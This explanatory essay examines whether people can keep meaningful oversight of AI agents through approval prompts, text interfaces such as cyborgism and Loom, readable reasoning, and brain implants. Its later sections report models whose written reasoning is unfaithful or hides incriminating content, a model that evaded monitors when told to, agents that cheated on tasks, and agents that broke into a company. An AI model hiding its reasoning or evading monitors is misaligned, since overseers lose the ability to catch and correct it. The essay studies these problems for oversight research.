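# Hybrid human and machine systems: whether people can stay in the loop of advanced AI

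## What it means to keep a person in the loop

A hybrid system combines human thought and machine computation on one task, and its results depend on both. Writers on AI sometimes call the two parts "carbon" and "silicon", after the chemical basis of living tissue and the material of computer chips. Some people propose to keep advanced AI under human control by deliberately building hybrids. They would join a person to a language model through text, as in a proposal called cyborgism, or through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. They believe human control weakens because the link between person and machine is narrow, and that engineers can widen it. Critics answer that people think too slowly, so a system that waits for them will lose to one that does not.

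Much of the argument concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, with little human input. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent for a page where users can reset their passwords. The agent reads the existing code, drafts a change and waits for the programmer to approve or reject it. The change takes effect only if she approves it. The agent then drafts the next one. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, long worked roughly like this. By default it asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. In August 2026 the company replaced most of those requests with an automated check, for reasons given in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

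### In, on and out of the loop

A programmer who must approve each change an AI agent makes is in the loop, because the agent cannot proceed until she acts. If the agent applies its changes as it goes, while she watches and can interrupt, she is on the loop. If nobody watches and nobody can step in, people are out of the loop. People have long used the same terms in debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to distinguish robots that fire only on a human command, robots that fire by themselves while an operator supervises and can override them, and robots that select and attack targets with no human input.

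Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that being "in" the loop differs in kind from being "on" it, rather than being one step up a scale of human involvement. A process with a person in the loop produces no output without her contribution, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that runs without her. An older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", but if the person does nothing, the computer never acts under the first rule and does act under the second.

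Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving-vehicle company, runs agents overnight that return finished code changes for review by morning. If nothing enters the shared program before that review, Nuro's engineers are in the loop when deciding whether to accept the changes, but not during the many steps that produced them.

Oversight means people checking what an AI system does and being able to correct or stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that the person typically has the authority to influence the system. None of the three positions guarantees oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call human-in-the-loop a common approach to oversight but warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Baum and Laux classify the oversight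 that the European Union's AI Act demands as a form of being on the loop that also requires the person to be prepared and able to intervene. On their account, a mandatory signature is still a gate even when it has become routine. I think the most useful part of their scheme is that it separates the approving programmer's two jobs, approving and checking, since she can keep approving long after she has stopped checking.

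A person on the loop can also fail by running out of time. Human Rights Watch cite the military analyst Peter W. Singer on C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Singer wrote that its operator has about half a second to override it, and that few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch therefore count a weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is too limited to matter, even if someone is officially on the loop. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* makes the same point about speed and scale in general, and warns that the risks are greater when the supervisor is remote.

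Many practitioners expect to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Almost all of those quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as the current default. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

### What passes between the person and the agent

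A channel is any route by which information passes between person and machine, such as text, speech, a screen or an implant. The programmer receives information through a screen and sends it through a keyboard. Information is measured in bits, and a channel's bandwidth is the number of bits it carries per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin came up heads. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, or three bits.

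A yes-or-no approval carries at most one bit of information, and less when the answer is predictable. If a programmer approves with probability *p*, her answer carries on average no more than −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, which gives at most about 0.19 bits per prompt. When the agent presented a whole plan, they rejected 39% of them, which gives at most about 0.96 bits per plan, not counting any comments they typed. People seem to contribute much more of their own judgment when they decide on a plan than when they decide on a single command.

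The low figure for commands does not prove neglect, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97%. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swap one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

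Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes would have no consequences for them, and people working on their own code may be more careful. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline over the session, since the stakes were just as low at the beginning. The decline fits what Anthropic and others call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

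The agent sends the programmer far more information than it receives. Besides the proposed change, it produces intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, a choice of tools and a plan that may change as it works. Mitchell and colleagues describe this material as dense, lengthy and scattered over many components, and say that agents generate it faster than users can meaningfully review it.

Latency is the delay between asking the human a question and getting an answer. Suppose the agent takes ten seconds to draft each change and the programmer takes twenty to respond. The agent is then idle for two-thirds of the session, and even a much faster agent would need at least twenty seconds per change. If she goes to lunch, work stops until she returns. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the drawback of asking the user about every file write and command is that they cannot start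 a large task and walk away.

Latency and bandwidth are separate properties of a channel. An emergency stop button transmits a single bit quickly, while a long written specification transmits far more information but may take a week to arrive. Which property matters more depends on what the person is trying to do.

A person in the loop may be steering, which means telling the machine what to do, or verifying, which means checking whether what it did or plans to do is right. Asking for a password page is steering, while reading the resulting code and trying it out is verifying. A rejection with a comment, such as "keep the old page as well", involves both. Verifying usually takes more effort, because one sentence can set off hundreds of lines of changes that somebody then has to check. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the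 agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of a close partnership between people and computers is much older than AI agents. Its best-known early statement is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist. He expected people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. In present terms, people would both steer the work and verify the results.

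In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. Still, the finding explains why he expected so much from a partnership in which machines could do the routine work that filled most of his hours and leave all the decisions to people.

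Licklider also saw the mismatch between people and computers that critics of hybrid systems now stress. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", though with many nerve channels active in parallel, and described computers as very fast and accurate but single-minded. A large computer of 1960 was too fast and too costly to dedicate to one person's thinking, so he wanted many users to share it. He thought language was perhaps the most serious obstacle. People instruct each other by naming goals, whereas programmers of his day had to specify every step. An agent that accepts "add a password-reset page" and works out the steps has largely removed that obstacle, but its work is harder to verify because the programmer no longer knows the steps in advance.

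Licklider expected the partnership to end, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working on Air Force research had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He reckoned this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". An interval like this, when people with machines outperform both people alone and machines alone, is a cyborg period. Chess had one when teams of humans and computers played.

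He also drew a distinction that fits the approving programmer uncomfortably well. In some automated systems of the 1950s, he observed, people remained mainly to do what engineers could not feasibly automate. He regarded these systems not as symbiotic but as attempts at full automation that had fallen short.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, cared more about the person's powers as a whole than about dividing the work. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treated a trained person and his tools, language and methods as one system, and asked how to improve it. His example is an architect who designs a building on a screen three feet across, helped by a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect decides on the form and the materials. The clerk redraws the views, looks things up and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road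 between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The human in Engelbart's system makes policy, sets goals and supervises, and at times he also does the work of the clerk and the janitor.

The channel was already central for Engelbart, who wrote that a person's whole effect on the world stems from what he can transmit through "limited motor channels", based on what comes in through his limited senses. To show what a worse channel would do, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Their writing was slower and less precise, and it had to be larger when they hurried. Engelbart suggested that a civilisation with only brick pencils would have developed different records and concepts, and perhaps different thoughts. The experiment shows only that a clumsy tool slows handwriting, so his claim about civilisation is conjecture. People today make the same conjecture in reverse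 when they expect a wider channel to improve the thinking on both sides of it.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a human can stay in the loop may mean any of three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether a person can follow what the system does. The second is whether the person's input determines what it does. The third is whether the system can compete in speed, cost and quality with one that has no person in it.

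A programmer who clicks "approve" by reflex has control only in the sense that nothing runs without her click. She isn't following what the agent does, so she approves the dangerous command along with the rest. Another programmer who gets a complete and accurate record of the agent's work after its changes have gone live may follow every step, but he can only alter what the agent does next time.

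A third programmer reads each change, understands it and rejects the bad ones. She follows the work and her answers determine the result, which is about as much as anyone could ask of oversight. But she has to compete with teams that let their agents run without stopping for approval. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted the automated check, users completed about 25% more pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for inclusion in a shared program). This is weak evidence of how much careful review slows a team down, because the customers chose the new mode themselves and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. The users they outpaced also mostly weren't reading carefully, judging by the 97% approval rate and the tester study. A programmer who did read everything would presumably fall further behind.

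We also can't assume that the careful reader makes up for her slowness by being safer. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model did the grading, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The people approving actions were also ordinary users, including tired ones, rather than careful readers like her. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

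## Proposals that connect people and models through text

A programmer who approves an agent's changes gets involved after the agent has worked out what to propose. Some researchers suggest involving people earlier, through text. In cyborgism, a person shapes the model's writing while the model produces it. In another design, the model writes out its steps in ordinary language, and a person can read, replace or veto any of them.

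In *Cyborgism* (2023), Kees and the pseudonymous janus proposed the first design on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. They wanted to speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI had recently announced a plan to hand much of that research to automated assistants, with people mostly overseeing them. Kees and janus wanted people to keep doing the thinking instead, using a language model to extend what they could do.

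### Why cyborgism starts from base models

Developers train a base model only to predict text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In symbols, this probability is *P*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), and the probability of a whole continuation is the product of these terms, one per token.

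Kees and janus call any system of this kind a simulator. It predicts how a situation will develop, updates the situation by sampling from the prediction, and repeats. If the text opens with two people arguing on a forum, the model continues the argument in both voices. Unlike a chat assistant, it has no fixed character.

This makes a base model a poor assistant. The paper lists four reasons: the model doesn't pursue a goal, loses coherence over long documents, knows nothing about the present beyond what is in the prompt, and varies wildly in quality from one sample to the next. Developers usually treat these as faults and correct them with further training, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

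Kees and janus had two objections to the corrections. The first was that they were dangerous, because a model that holds a goal, keeps its train of thought and behaves reliably is most of the way to being an autonomous agent. They expected such agents to take control of the future away from people unless people coordinated to prevent it. They expected the same of an "oracle" that only answers questions and a "genie" that carries out one order and waits for the next, since both need nearly all the skills of an agent.

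They also argued that the training removes abilities a researcher could use. A base model can start from any premise, however odd, and write as almost any kind of author. Its output is uneven, but that matters less to a researcher, who can sample twenty ideas and keep the best, than to a company selling a product, which has to worry about the worst answer.

So the proposal was to leave the model unchanged and have a person supply the goals, memory and judgement. In a cyborg, as the proposal defines it, the human is in control because she "is the only one steering". An agent may take a step because it leads towards an outcome the agent prefers, but a base model, on this account, never gives a less accurate prediction to steer the text towards an outcome. Any consistent direction must therefore come from the person's choices.

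### Steering with Loom

Their main example of a cyborg's tool is Loom, a program that janus wrote after months of experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. janus first used the model through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. The first continuation was usually far worse than the model's best, each retry took about 15 seconds, and the game could not keep several versions of a story. janus then built a web page that showed up to a dozen continuations at once, and later wrote Loom.

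Suppose a researcher types half a paragraph on why an approval button gives weak oversight. Loom shows her five continuations, each about a paragraph long. Two repeat her point, one changes the subject and one gets a fact wrong. The fifth compares the button to the second signature on a cheque. She prunes the first four, changes a word in the fifth and asks for five more continuations from there. If the comparison doesn't help her argument, she goes back to an earlier paragraph and starts another branch. Loom stores both branches in a tree.

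janus often looked at fewer than five continuations and sometimes at more than a hundred, and usually chose again within a paragraph. Most of the steering came from these selections. What janus typed was often only the first half of a sentence, or a single word. The largest tree reached about 10,000 pages, with a longest branch of about 300.

In a chat window, the user types a request and gets one finished answer. *Sculpted Interaction*, an essay on interface design, traces this "assistant" format to safety research rather than to studies of users. Loom lets the user and the model exchange more information. It shows the user several samples instead of one, so she learns what else the model might have written. It can also colour each token by how probable the model rated it. The user in turn makes a decision at every paragraph, before a mistake or a dull idea has shaped the rest of the text.

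Each choice still conveys little information, at most log₂ *N* bits for *N* continuations, which is about 2.3 bits for five and 6.6 bits for a hundred. A long, careful chat message carries more than that, so Loom's advantage lies in how often and how early the person chooses. Going from five options to a hundred makes the person read twenty times as much text to convey less than three times as much information.

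By the same arithmetic, a person can be the only one steering a text and still determine only a small part of what it contains. If a user makes three five-way choices per page, a 300-page branch contains 900 choices, which supply at most about 2,100 bits of selection. Apart from whatever she types, the rest comes from the model and chance. janus noticed this limit in practice and wrote that it was possible to constrain any feature of the text, but only so many at once for a given bandwidth.

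### The later stages, and how the plan could fail

Loom is part of a five-stage plan that Kees and janus labelled "extremely speculative". The first stage needs no new tools. People already imagine what a critical colleague would say, or picture a plan going wrong to find its weak point, and they could learn to use a language model in the same way. The second stage is better software, such as Loom. In the third, developers would fine-tune models on records of people working this way, perhaps with a separate model for each user. In the fourth, users would share their personal models, forming what Kees and janus call "hiveminds". The fifth adds hardware, such as scalp sensors that record brain activity, eye trackers and augmented-reality displays.

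They called the end point a "neocortex prosthesis". The name is based on a theory that the brain, too, runs a predictive model much like GPT. They said they knew very little about the brain and called this their most tenuous claim about it.

They also acknowledged that the project might fail because it didn't speed up research very much. Most of the evidence was anecdotal. janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, though about six months of intensive use had helped indirectly, by improving janus's understanding of how language models behave. Some commenters expected little speed-up because of Amdahl's law, which implies that the human's share of the work limits how fast the whole can go.

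"Cyborgism" raised a second worry, that its approach would slide into building agents. It compared this to designing a missile. Better fins and sights make the missile more accurate, but nobody can predict the wind perfectly, so eventually the designer installs a computer that corrects the course in flight. The missile becomes much more accurate, and the machine now does some of the aiming. Likewise, anyone who has records of people steering a model will be tempted to train a model to do the steering. The third stage of the proposal would collect such records, and "Cyborgism" conceded in a footnote that careless work at that stage could make GPT more like an agent.

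Kees and janus worried most that researchers who make AI more powerful could use the same tools to work faster. They considered avoiding public demonstrations or keeping the software closed, but expected these measures to be less effective the better the tools worked. They said they had to be willing to shut the project down.

### Who controls the pair

A commenter on the essay wrote that the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg is that nobody knows how to tell whether the person still controls the pair. The reply from the authors' side agreed that the question was critical, since the whole point was to keep the human fully in control, but asked whether cyborgs were any worse than other systems with a human in the loop. The essay acknowledges a "significant risk" of building systems in which the human is not the source of the goals. It lists a formal account of agency as unfinished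 work, needed so that the method's safety would not depend entirely on its users' good judgement.

Another commenter, who liked the proposal, said the claim about steering was false unless qualified. Text is full of people who want things, and a model that continues such text can produce characters who pursue goals with some persistence. Someone else expected control to fail because the combination of person and machine would develop goals that neither had before, rather than because the two would struggle against each other.

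The model can also influence the person. One reader who had built something similar said that he lost the barrier between his own thoughts and the generated text, and that he lost a lot of sleep. janus had also experienced the loss of this barrier and had designed interfaces to cause it, believing that a good interface should be invisible. janus added that seeing many continuations side by side gave some protection, because each then looked arbitrary, but that things in the text that felt true still had an effect.

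This exchange weakens the claim more than the abstract objection does. The user picks each continuation, but after hundreds of pages the model's writing may have changed what she likes. Anthropic could measure its testers' attention by planting a dangerous command that every careful reader should refuse. Loom has no obvious equivalent test, because nobody knows what the user would have chosen had she never read the model's text.

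### What became of cyborgism

The cyborgism project released another tool, Pantheon, in July 2024. *Pantheon Interface* (2024) explains that the tool reverses the usual arrangement by having the AI prompt the human. The user types her thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and AI characters called daemons add questions and comments. Each daemon generates a long list of possible responses, then narrows it to one. The daemons read only what the user has written, not each other's remarks.

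The team had planned to build Pantheon around base models. Their prompts produced interesting characters, but the characters wrote nonsense when given the user's own writing, which looked nothing like the prompt. The team therefore used an ordinary chat model for the daemons and a base model only to guess what the user might write next. The chat model tended to give the same stock responses, so the team had the daemons favour surprising comments. One tester then found that they discarded the obvious follow-up questions he wanted.

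Loom users typically intervene as little as possible to avoid disturbing the model's natural behaviour, so the person does most of the adapting. This kind of wider channel between person and model is open mainly to people willing to learn the model's habits, and they can send through it only what fits the existing text.

The Pantheon team expected to mostly move on to other projects, and Loom had not become a standard product. In comments from 2023, janus described the public version of Loom as old and difficult to use, and the newer versions as private. Other writers on LessWrong were still linking to the original essay in April 2026, but AI companies had moved in the direction it warned against. OpenAI (2026) describes its "dots", which run on its model GPT-6 Astra, as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Neither *Cyborgism* nor the Pantheon announcement compares people who used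 the tools with people who didn't, so the case for both still rests on users' reports.

### Components that work in ordinary language

In the second design, machines do many steps themselves, but each step is meant to be one that a person could understand or take over. Suppose the agent that builds a password page has four components. The first lists the places in the code that handle passwords, the second turns the list into a plan, the third writes the code, and the fourth tests it and reports the results. If each component receives only the text that the previous one wrote, the programmer can read what passes between them, replace the plan with her own, or stop the work before any code is written.

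Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) comes close to this design, although it does not require ordinary language as the medium. Conjecture, an AI company whose staff also helped develop the ideas behind cyborgism, wanted machines that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It called computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and wanted designers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they used it. It modeled this on the programming language Rust, in which programmers must label any section that bypasses the normal memory checks as "unsafe".

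Under Conjecture's test for whether a component qualifies, replacing the people in any system with emulations should not drastically change how the system behaves. Keeping people in the loop requires the reverse: a person must be able to replace a component. That seems plausible if the component does a job small enough for a person and does it the way a person would, though the person would be much slower.

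Conjecture conceded that this was a slower path to powerful AI. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that took a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than the later and in some ways simpler AlphaZero. It also withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful systems. That left outsiders little to build on, and a LessWrong reader of *Cognitive Emulation* complained that the plan was disconnected from all other safety work and would matter only if Conjecture was "extraordinarily successful".

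Other developers partly connected people and models through text without planning to. They found that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, and then trained "reasoning models" to do so at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this readable reasoning gives people a rare chance to see what an AI system intends before it acts. About forty researchers wrote the paper, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

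The main argument for these proposals concerns the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. To produce a token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can return from a high layer to a low one only when the model writes a token and then reads it. If each layer counts as one step of computation, a model with *L* layers that writes *k* intermediate tokens can carry out a chain of at most (*k* + 1)*L* dependent steps. A model with 100 layers must therefore write at least nine intermediate tokens to complete 1,000 steps in sequence. When a problem needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, some of the work has to pass through the text.

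The limit doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words roughly as people do because models learned from human writing, but they present this as a default that training could change. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the text includes the reasoning a monitor needs to see. A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning on easier tasks, so a monitor relies on the model's tendency to do so anyway. That tendency has been useful in practice, since models that cheated on a task often wrote that they were going to.

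Readable reasoning also gives a person less control than the four components would. Its steps don't have separate, known functions, and the proposed monitor is an automated system that flags suspicious passages, so people may see only those. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* doesn't recommend showing all the reasoning to users. If it became an interface for users, companies would be under pressure to train models to make it look safe, and it might then no longer reflect what the models are doing.

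Users see different amounts of a model's reasoning depending on the company. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows only summaries, Anthropic has offered a mode that returns the raw text, and Google displays the full text in one of its consoles but doesn't return it to programs that call the model.

### How readable reasoning breaks down

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer immediately and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words reveal little about that computation. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see.

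Each needs a different test. Researchers can put a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. They can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or reword it and see whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of such tests.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives evidence that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful even when the model needs it to reach its answer. On multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, two small models sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they reasoned in writing, so they can't have settled on it beforehand. Monitoring still failed in some of these cases. The argument from layers shows that something must pass through the text, but the text can still omit the reason a monitor is looking for.

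A model's written reasoning can also be faithful without being useful to a monitor, since the monitor may misread it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore separates the link between the model's computation and its written reasoning from the link between that reasoning and whoever reads it.

A model can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. In a looped transformer, information goes through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. If it loops *R* times, the limit above becomes (*k* + 1)*RL*. With four loops, the model that had to write nine intermediate tokens could write only two. Developers have a reason to use looping, because it lets a model do more computation for each token it writes.

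Looping can make a model harder to monitor on some tasks without making it unreadable. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small looped models at different numbers of loops. When the models were under pressure to hide things and the monitor saw only their written reasoning, more loops made monitoring worse on one group of tasks and changed little on five others. Much larger models may behave differently.

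Even reasoning that stays in words can become hard to follow. Davies and Bearman report that when OpenAI described a case of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language "translations" next to the agents' original reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score from 0 to 4, given by an AI grader that researchers have checked against human ratings. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already proposed measuring both legibility and coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains.

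The amount of text, which Mitchell and colleagues warned about, is another problem because a person can't sensibly veto a step she hasn't had time to read. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported in September that people can't realistically monitor the models without more AI. OpenAI already runs automated monitoring on every external use of Astra that involves tools. Under this arrangement, the person reads what one machine has selected from another's reasoning, and she can veto only the steps the monitor shows her.

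### Monitorability in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, gave the clearest sign that readable reasoning was becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI saw no evidence that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

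OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. That is reassuring only if the flags don't depend much on the written reasoning, because otherwise a model that reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

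Astra also depends less on written reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's fuller report, which describes the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning as "greatly expanded". Press reports attributed this to a looped design. Tech Brew described the looping as limited, and Davies and Bearman say OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design. According to Axios, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

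The other leading developers have also reported difficulties. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's concerns about its most powerful models and Google DeepMind's statement that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models. Google DeepMind also found that Argon's reasoning was still legible and informative, and saw no increase in the model's control over its reasoning after accounting for length. The companies use different tests, so these reports don't show whose models are easiest to monitor.

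The written record is still useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, investigators reconstructed what had happened from the agents' written reasoning, Tech Brew reported. OpenAI has said its monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Davies and Bearman point out that relying on written reasoning works only as long as the reasoning stays monitorable.

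Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". At Astra's launch, he said OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a certain level", and would hold back from scaling them up until it regained enough confidence, according to TechRadar. He did not specify the level in that statement.

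## Proposals that connect people and models through the brain

A person who works with a model through text has to type or speak to it, then read or listen to its output. A brain-computer interface could bypass these steps by reading signals from the brain or stimulating it. *Bidirectional brain-computer interfaces* (National Research Council Canada and Defence Research and Development Canada, 2023) uses the word "bidirectional" for devices that do both at once.

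Devices that read from or write to the brain already exist for narrow medical purposes. An implant in the part of the brain that controls movement picks up an attempt to move a hand, and software turns the attempt into cursor movement. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) says such a device repairs the link between intention and action and leaves the patient's private thoughts alone. Some stimulators, which write to the brain, use a small model that learns a rule for one patient. The model tracks a rhythm in the patient's brain and adjusts the voltage or frequency of the stimulation within ten milliseconds. A learned rule therefore already determines what some devices write to the brain, though it controls very little. People who want to merge with AI have much broader devices in mind.

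### Musk's argument from bandwidth

Elon Musk started the implant company Neuralink because he was worried about AI. The blogger Tim Urban interviewed him at length for *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published on Wait But Why in 2017. Musk told him that people are already cyborgs because their phones and computers act as a "digital tertiary layer" outside the skull. In his description, the first two layers are the limbic system, which produces drives and emotions, and the cortex, which reasons.

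On this view, people already have the extra layer and lack only a good connection to it. Musk compared the present connection to a "tiny straw". He thought output was the worst part and had got worse as people went from typing with ten fingers to two thumbs. He also complained that language loses detail, because a speaker must compress a thought into words and the listener has to guess what they meant. He expected a direct neural interface to increase the speed by many orders of magnitude.

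Musk wanted the interface to link each user to a customised AI that would feel like part of her. If the AI solved a problem, she would think that she had solved it. If it disagreed with her plan, she would experience the argument as her own thinking. Urban struggled to keep this idea clear. One night he understood how the AI could be him, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, they both ended up confused.

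Musk's case for safety builds on this. In his view, if the channel is too slow, the AI will "just go by itself" because waiting for people isn't worthwhile. He thinks the AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them, and that a wide enough channel would make it part of them instead. He also argued that if billions of people each had such an extension, they would decide about the future together, and no single person or group could use AI to dominate the rest.

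The first step is plausible, since it is the latency problem of the approving programmer on a larger scale. The second is much weaker, because the speed of a connection doesn't determine whether the two sides have the same goals. Musk hoped the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. But the cortex and limbic system are connected about as closely as any two systems could be, and Urban still describes them as wanting different things, as when one wants to procrastinate and the other wants to work. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, adds that the comparison is "leaky", since the limbic system is not an optimiser with its own goals that is more intelligent than the cortex. An advanced AI might have its own goals and be more intelligent than the person it is connected to.

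Urban also told Musk that a computer would still think far faster than the person attached to it. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". If thinking is the slow part, as research discussed by the implant company Paradromics suggests, getting information out of the brain faster would help less than Musk hoped.

### Altman's "one team"

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a different argument the same year in *The Merge*. Bandwidth hardly matters in his account, and a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or simply becoming very close friends with a chatbot. He argued that two species will fight if both want to be the dominant one on the planet and only one can be. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put people and machines on one team whose members cared about each other. The alternative he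 described was that people start up digital intelligence and then fade away. The Nation (2026) reads him as arguing, in effect, that people can survive superintelligence only by joining it.

According to this argument, merging humans and machines would mean they were no longer separate groups whose interests could clash. This could be true even if the connection were slow, so evidence about bandwidth can't refute it.

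This argument has the same gap as Musk's, though. The conflict comes from the two sides' different goals, and joining them does not by itself change those goals, just as departments can still fight over the budget after two companies merge. Altman's own evidence strengthens this objection. He believed that the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He wrote that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do. These systems were closely connected to their users, but they still optimised for what their creators had told them to.

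Altman later described a partial merge in *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected many people to go on living much as before, while at least some decided to "plug in". This would still leave the people who hadn't plugged in on one side of a dividing line.

### Merge Labs

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to build such a device. The company launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and others, as Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported. OpenAI's share of the money is unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says Altman takes part "in a personal capacity".

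Merge Labs wants to avoid the main drawback of implants like Neuralink's, which is that an electrode detects only the neurons close to it. Even the most aggressive current implants reach only a few millimetres into the brain. Going deeper risks damage, and scar tissue weakens the signal over time. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and pick out detail of about a tenth of a millimetre. Merge Labs hopes to connect with neurons through "molecules instead of electrodes", by adding proteins that would make the neurons' activity easier for ultrasound to detect.

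Most of this technology does not yet exist in a form usable in a medical device. Merge Labs hasn't said how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory assumes the company would use gene therapy, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years. Merge Labs also has a competitor in Bridge Neurotech, which raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*).

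Merge Labs' stated aims have little to do with controlling AI. Its mission is to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Blania told Core Memory that once AI is very capable, people will need such a device to become more creative and understand things better. According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), investors expect people to be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains to benefit from advanced AI. OpenAI says it invested because people benefit when they can express their intent more directly. That would help people steer AI, but none of them explains how the device would help a person verify what an AI has done.

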